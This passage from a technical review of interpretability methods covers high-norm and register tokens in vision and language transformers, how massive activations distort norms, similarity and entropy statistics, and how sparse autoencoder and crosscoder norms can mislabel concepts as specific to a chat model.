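| Average | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Random noise with the usual mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

The rows other than zeroing show that the model needs plausible values in the registers, but not the values for the current image. A researcher who only zeroed the registers would have concluded that their content was essential. Averaging can reveal that a token's content matters, since replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the level of random guessing. Parodi and colleagues could also read an image's class from individual registers, but the model did not need that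 information for these tasks.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the original probing results in DINOv2 and two other models. However, adding the registers to a classifier that already had the class token and the average patch changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. In PVT, another kind of vision transformer, high-norm tokens predicted the image's class less accurately than ordinary ones (63.5 against 69.3 per cent). They also found tokens that received very high attention without having a high norm, so attention can't replace the norm for identifying high-norm tokens.

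Registers do vary somewhat between images, however. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used linear probes to predict an image's average colour. Adding the registers to the average patch raised the variance explained from 73.5 to 82.0 per cent. They also trained a decoder to rebuild images from patches and registers. When they kept the patches fixed but took the registers from a recoloured version of the same image, the output's colour moved about halfway towards that of the recoloured version.

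The decoder is a separate network trained to use whatever the registers contain, so this result does not show that DINOv2 itself uses their colour information. Average ablation doesn't show that the information is absent, because recognizing an aircraft rarely depends on the overall tint of a photograph. Training can also give registers a different role. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images together and uses registers to exchange information between images. The paper reports that these registers are also useful for other tasks.

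High-norm tokens can also hide local information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these tokens to a few neurons and shows how to move them to other patches. Placing high-norm tokens over misleading text in an image made the model 43 per cent more robust to that text. This fits the mechanism in language models, where normalization leaves little of a token's other content once a few coordinates become massive.

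### Statistics that one token can dominate

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first with an activation norm of 3,000 and the others with a norm of 20. The average norm is 23, close to an ordinary token's, but the standard deviation is 94, although 999 of the norms are identical. If the text had only ten tokens, the average would be 318. Judged by the average, short texts would therefore seem to have much larger activations than long ones, although the median is 20 in both cases.

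Averaging the hidden states themselves, a common way to get one vector for a whole text, causes a similar problem. In a ten-token text, a value of 2,500 in one coordinate of the first token's hidden state adds 250 to that coordinate of the average. If the other coordinates are around 1, any two short texts will have a cosine similarity of almost 1, whatever they are about.

#### Entropy across layers

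Researchers had also found that the entropy of hidden states drops sharply in the middle layers of language models, and some had interpreted this as the network compressing information. To calculate this entropy, one finds perpendicular directions such that the first captures as much as possible of the states' total squared length, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If pⱼ is the share captured by direction j, then

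H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long state forces H down. Let c be the first token's squared norm divided by the sum of the others' squared norms, and let α be the share of the others' squared length that lies along the first token's direction. Then

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

For the text of 1,000 tokens, c is 9,000,000/399,600, or about 22.5. Even if α is zero, the first direction captures at least 96 per cent of the total. If the other 999 states are perpendicular to one another and to the first, their entropy is almost 10 bits, the maximum for 999 states. Including the first token lowers the entropy to 0.68 bits, although the other states are unchanged.

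In real models, changes in entropy from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the first token's norm. Preventing the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B kept entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02. Gemma 7B is an exception, reaching the same result because the other tokens' norms fall rather than the first token's norm rising. The formula covers both cases because c depends only on the ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms.

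Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the drop in entropy as a real stage of processing, in which the model compresses its representations and stops mixing information between tokens. The drop is weak evidence that the model compresses the text's content, because the example shows that it can occur with no change to any other token. Middle layers also often work best for tasks that use hidden states to represent a text's meaning, which would be surprising if they had lost most of that meaning. Calculating the entropy without the long states would show how much the remaining tokens compress.

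#### Training a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can have the same imbalance. They are usually trained to minimize the squared error of their reconstructions, so failing to rebuild the first token would add 9,000,000 to that error, compared with 400 for an ordinary token. Since the first token's state points in nearly the same direction in every text, a single latent could rebuild most of it. That latent would account for about 96 per cent of the total squared length in the example, even if the autoencoder rebuilt nothing else. A high overall reconstruction score would then be very weak evidence that the other latents are good.

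### When to exclude these tokens

Researchers can justifiably leave out tokens with massive activations when they use recorded states to train a dictionary or to calculate statistics about a text's content, such as typical norms, similarities or entropy. The model has already run normally, so leaving these tokens out doesn't change its computation. Excluding the first token is especially safe in a left-to-right language model because that token's state can't contain any information about the words after it.

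Delimiters need more care because they can hold information about the preceding text. Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions at the full stop after each statement, and one of their models, LLaMA-2-70B, can have massive activations at delimiters. Dropping every token whose state has a large norm could therefore discard the states that contain the concept. Removing only the massive coordinates would keep the rest of each recorded state. A researcher can check whether the model uses a token's content by replacing the token's whole state with the average state for that kind of token.

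Excluding a sink token from the analysis is not justified when the claim is about attention itself or the constants a model relies on, because the sink is then part of the mechanism under study. Reasons for excluding the token from the analysis also don't justify deleting it or zeroing its large values while the model runs.

Steering by rotation moves these tokens' states much further than those of ordinary tokens. A rotation of 14.4 degrees moves a state of norm 20 by 5 and a state of norm 3,000 by about 750. This may be one reason rotating every state by the same angle did so much damage in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments. Repeating the experiments without rotating the sink tokens would test this.

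## The norms of learned dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a constant vector b and a sum of latents:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each activation f changes with the input, while its vector d stays fixed. Researchers usually read f as the strength of a concept. Only the product of f and d enters the sum, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the sum unchanged. The same is true of a neuron's activation and its output weights. For example, an activation of 2 with the vector (0, 1, 0) is equivalent to an activation of 20 with (0, 0.1, 0).

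This freedom also affects training. To keep most latents inactive on any one input, many autoencoders use an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the activations to the training loss. Training could make a penalty on the activations alone as small as it liked by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. Researchers prevent this by fixing every vector's norm at 1 or by penalizing the product, as in the loss given by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*:

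loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Here ĥ is the reconstructed state and λ is the strength of the penalty. Scaling f up and d down by the same factor leaves this loss unchanged, so f‖d‖ is the quantity to compare across latents.

### Shrinkage

Under an L1 penalty, even f‖d‖ is smaller than the latent's true contribution. Suppose a state contains a units of a concept, and one latent has exactly the right direction and a norm of 1. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at

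f = a − λ/2 if a is greater than λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise

With λ = 1, a contribution of 1.6 becomes 1.1, one of 0.8 becomes 0.3, and one of 0.4 becomes 0. The first contribution is twice the second, but its activation is almost four times as large. An activation of zero doesn't show that the concept is absent, since the contribution may have been too small to outweigh the penalty.

Other autoencoders instead limit the number of active latents. They keep the largest activations and set the rest to zero. They don't penalize the size of the activations they keep, so in the example, the best activation for a latent that stays active is a itself.

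### A direction missing from the base model

Shrinkage led to a more serious error when researchers compared two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for several layers or models. A common use is to compare a base model with its chat version, which developers make by training the base model further on conversations. Each latent has a single activation but a separate vector for each model:

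h_base ≈ b_base + f₁d₁,base + … + fₘdₘ,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + f₁d₁,chat + … + fₘdₘ,chat

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its vector for the base model should have a norm near zero, because it has nothing to rebuild there. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent's base vector can therefore be up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. Rescaling a latent's activation and compensating in its vectors doesn't affect Δ, because this multiplies both vectors by the same constant.

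In early experiments, most latents fell into three clear groups, and researchers suggested that the chat-only ones were concepts introduced by chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training loss alone can produce this pattern. The original crosscoder penalizes f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each latent. If the chat vector has norm 1 and the base vector has norm 0.1, removing the base vector lowers the sum of norms from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors concatenated, the same change would lower that norm only from 1.005 to 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that concatenating the vectors doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

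Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty reduces its contribution there to zero. Suppose the concept contributes 1.6 to the chat state and 0.4 to the base state when present. Without a penalty, Δ would be 0.875, just below the cut-off. With λ = 1, the contributions shrink to 1.1 and 0, and Δ becomes 1. The base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

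In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns two latents for one concept, one for each model. If both decoder vectors have norm 1 and the activation is 2, a shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and a base-only and a chat-only latent with the same activation have a combined penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The pair also reconstructs both models' states as well as the shared latent does, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Splitting can even require fewer latents when the models use the concept on different but overlapping sets of inputs. An accurate description needs three latents, a shared one for the overlap and an exclusive one for each model, but two exclusive latents achieve the same loss.

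### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues ignore the latent's base vector and ask how well its chat vector explains the base model's states. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that comes closest to the base states by least squares. With d as the chat vector and h as the base state, summing over inputs gives

β = Σ f(d·h) / Σ f²‖d‖²

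A second β is calculated from the chat model's states, and the first β is divided by it. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. Multiplying f by a positive constant and dividing d by the same constant doesn't change β.

Suppose d has norm 1 and a latent's activations on three inputs are 2, 1 and 0. The table compares two possible base models.

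| Input | Activation f | d·h, chat model | d·h, first base model | d·h, second base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| β | | 5/5 = 1 | 2.5/5 = 0.5 | 0/5 = 0 |

The first base model contains the concept at half strength, so the ratio is 0.5 even if the crosscoder gives the latent a base vector of zero. The second base model has a ratio of 0, although its state on the third input has a large component along the same direction. The test uses only inputs on which the latent is active, so it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

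A ratio of 0.5 can arise either when the base model has the concept at half strength on every relevant input or when it has the concept at full strength on half of them.

Minder and colleagues separate the two failures by applying the same formula to parts of the base state. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting every other latent's contribution, and the reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's rebuilt state. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 1.1 to the rebuilt chat state. The error-based β is 0.4/1.1 for the base model and 1.6/1.1 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.25, which is the true ratio. In the decoupling example, the base-only twin has rebuilt the concept, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1. They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

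### How many latents survived

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only. Of these, 2,132 (67 per cent) had a ratio above 0.6, which the paper counts as a false label. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 latents and below 0.2 for 13. The number of latents that count as chat-only therefore depends heavily on how much of a concept the base model is allowed to contain.

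They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits active latents to an average of k per input by keeping only the nk largest values of f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) in a batch of n inputs. This removes the direct pressure to shrink a base vector to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept uses two places where a shared latent would use one. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder assigned only to the further-trained model, and how many of those assignments were false.

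| Models compared | L1, labelled | L1, false | BatchTopK, labelled | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

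The same formula and cut-off gave mostly false labels in one kind of dictionary and mostly correct ones in the other. For BatchTopK on Gemma, Δ also correlated strongly with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73). The last two rows are weaker support for BatchTopK, because the criterion selected nothing there and so could not make a false selection.

BatchTopK found more specific latents than the 134 labeled as such. When the researchers ranked its latents by Δ and looked beyond the usual cut-off, they counted 301 with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. The comparison was meant to cover 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, but the paper reports 3,269 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.8, so the two sets may have differed in size.

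The directions provide separate evidence of decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in how the models use the same direction.

### Closing the gap between the two models

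Minder and colleagues then tested whether the selected latents account for differences in the models' predictions. They added the chat contributions f·d_chat of a set of latents to the base model's state and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the normal chat model's on 512 conversations. The divergence with no latents added is the full gap. Adding all the latents in the dictionary closed 59 per cent of this gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens, with almost identical results for L1 and BatchTopK.

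Ranking the 3,176 L1 latents and an equal number of BatchTopK latents by Δ gave different results for the two crosscoders. On the early tokens, the higher-ranked half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower-ranked half only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half, or did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that worked almost as well as the best BatchTopK half. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but they could not be identified by the norm.

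This experiment tests whether a latent adds something the base state lacks, not whether the concept matters to the chat model. If the base state already has 1 unit of a concept and the chat state has 1.5, adding the latent's full 1.5 gives 2.5, which increases the error from 0.5 to 1. Adding a latent for a shared concept that was wrongly labeled chat-only can therefore make predictions worse, even if the chat model depends on that concept.

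The surviving BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One was active on questions about personal experience, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Others were active on false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or jokes. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Copying the chat model's whole state at only those tokens closed as much of the gap as the best half of the latents did, or slightly more.

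A dictionary with reliable labels can still miss much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole responses, the part of the chat state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as the part it reconstructed. A companion post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describes a simpler method, which trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat state minus the base state. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder's.

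### Later crosscoders

BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of latents that the two models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their test did not increase. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen a related effect under L1, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. In their simulations, this happened only when the dictionary had too few latents, so that an exclusive latent had to explain more to be included.

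Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the bias by reserving some latents for each model and fixing their vectors for the other model at zero. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had Qwen vectors about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors. A reserved latent's zero norm is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept, because the researchers set it. In a simulation with known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to reserved latents.

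They therefore needed a test that didn't use the norms. They trained a linear map from one model's states to the other's, used it to translate a latent's vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. Another language model then rated how similar the effects were. Reserved latents had different effects in the two models more often than the latents with the most extreme norms in the ordinary crosscoder, which suggests the reserved latents were more exclusive to one model. A poor translation could also make the effects differ, so the test can overstate how exclusive a latent is.

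Narrow training is harder for crosscoders because it changes little of the model's state. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' states, which gives small changes more weight. They studied ten models, including some trained on false facts and some trained to hint at a secret word. They still ranked latents by relative norm, but only to choose three candidates per model, which they then tested by steering. *ChronoLens* (2026), a method for measuring language change, also uses the norm as a first screen. It labels a latent as specific to one condition if its largest norm is at least four times the next largest, then relabels it as shared if its direction helps to explain the states in other conditions.

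Norms can also be misleading under BatchTopK when a crosscoder covers several layers of one model. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers, then summed each latent's norms across the layers and divided by the largest. The result is 1 if one layer has all the weight and 8 if the norms are equal. For Pythia-410M the average was above 7, which suggests that the latents span all eight layers. The researchers then removed one layer's input at a time and measured the relative change in each latent's activation. The same calculation applied to these changes gave only about 2, so the activations depended on roughly two layers.

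The two results are compatible because the norms reflect which layers a latent helps to rebuild, while the second measure reflects which layers determine its activation. Since the residual stream carries information forward, a latent could detect a digit in one layer and correctly rebuild it in all eight. An even spread of norms is therefore poor evidence that a latent combines information from many layers, and a low score on the second measure doesn't show that the other layers lack the concept.

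### Whether the model treats these directions as special

A dictionary learns directions that rebuild states efficiently, but later layers may not use those directions. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers rotated the last token's state in an early layer while keeping its norm fixed, then measured how far the state near the end of the model moved. Small rotations along a difference of means, such as English to Mandarin or Python to Haskell, had a clear effect. Rotations along sparse autoencoder directions needed much larger angles and mostly behaved like rotations along random directions, which were differences between real hidden states.

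This is evidence against assuming that a direction affects the model's behaviour because it is in a dictionary, but weaker evidence that the directions are meaningless. A latent may represent a narrow topic and have little effect on most texts, whereas switching from English to Mandarin changes almost every later prediction. Steering experiments by Kassem and colleagues show that some latents clearly affect behaviour, but they selected their latents and tested them one by one.

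A latent's effect can also depend on which other latents are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much each latent contributes to each neuron's input in a small model that writes stories. This contribution depends on the neuron's weights as well as the latent's size. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, the largest contribution averaged only 30 per cent of the total size of all contributions to a neuron. Keeping only the latent with the largest contribution at each neuron preserved about 10 per cent of the feed-forward block's performance. Adding a training penalty on the smaller contributions raised this to about 60 per cent, so how much that latent explains also depends on the training method.
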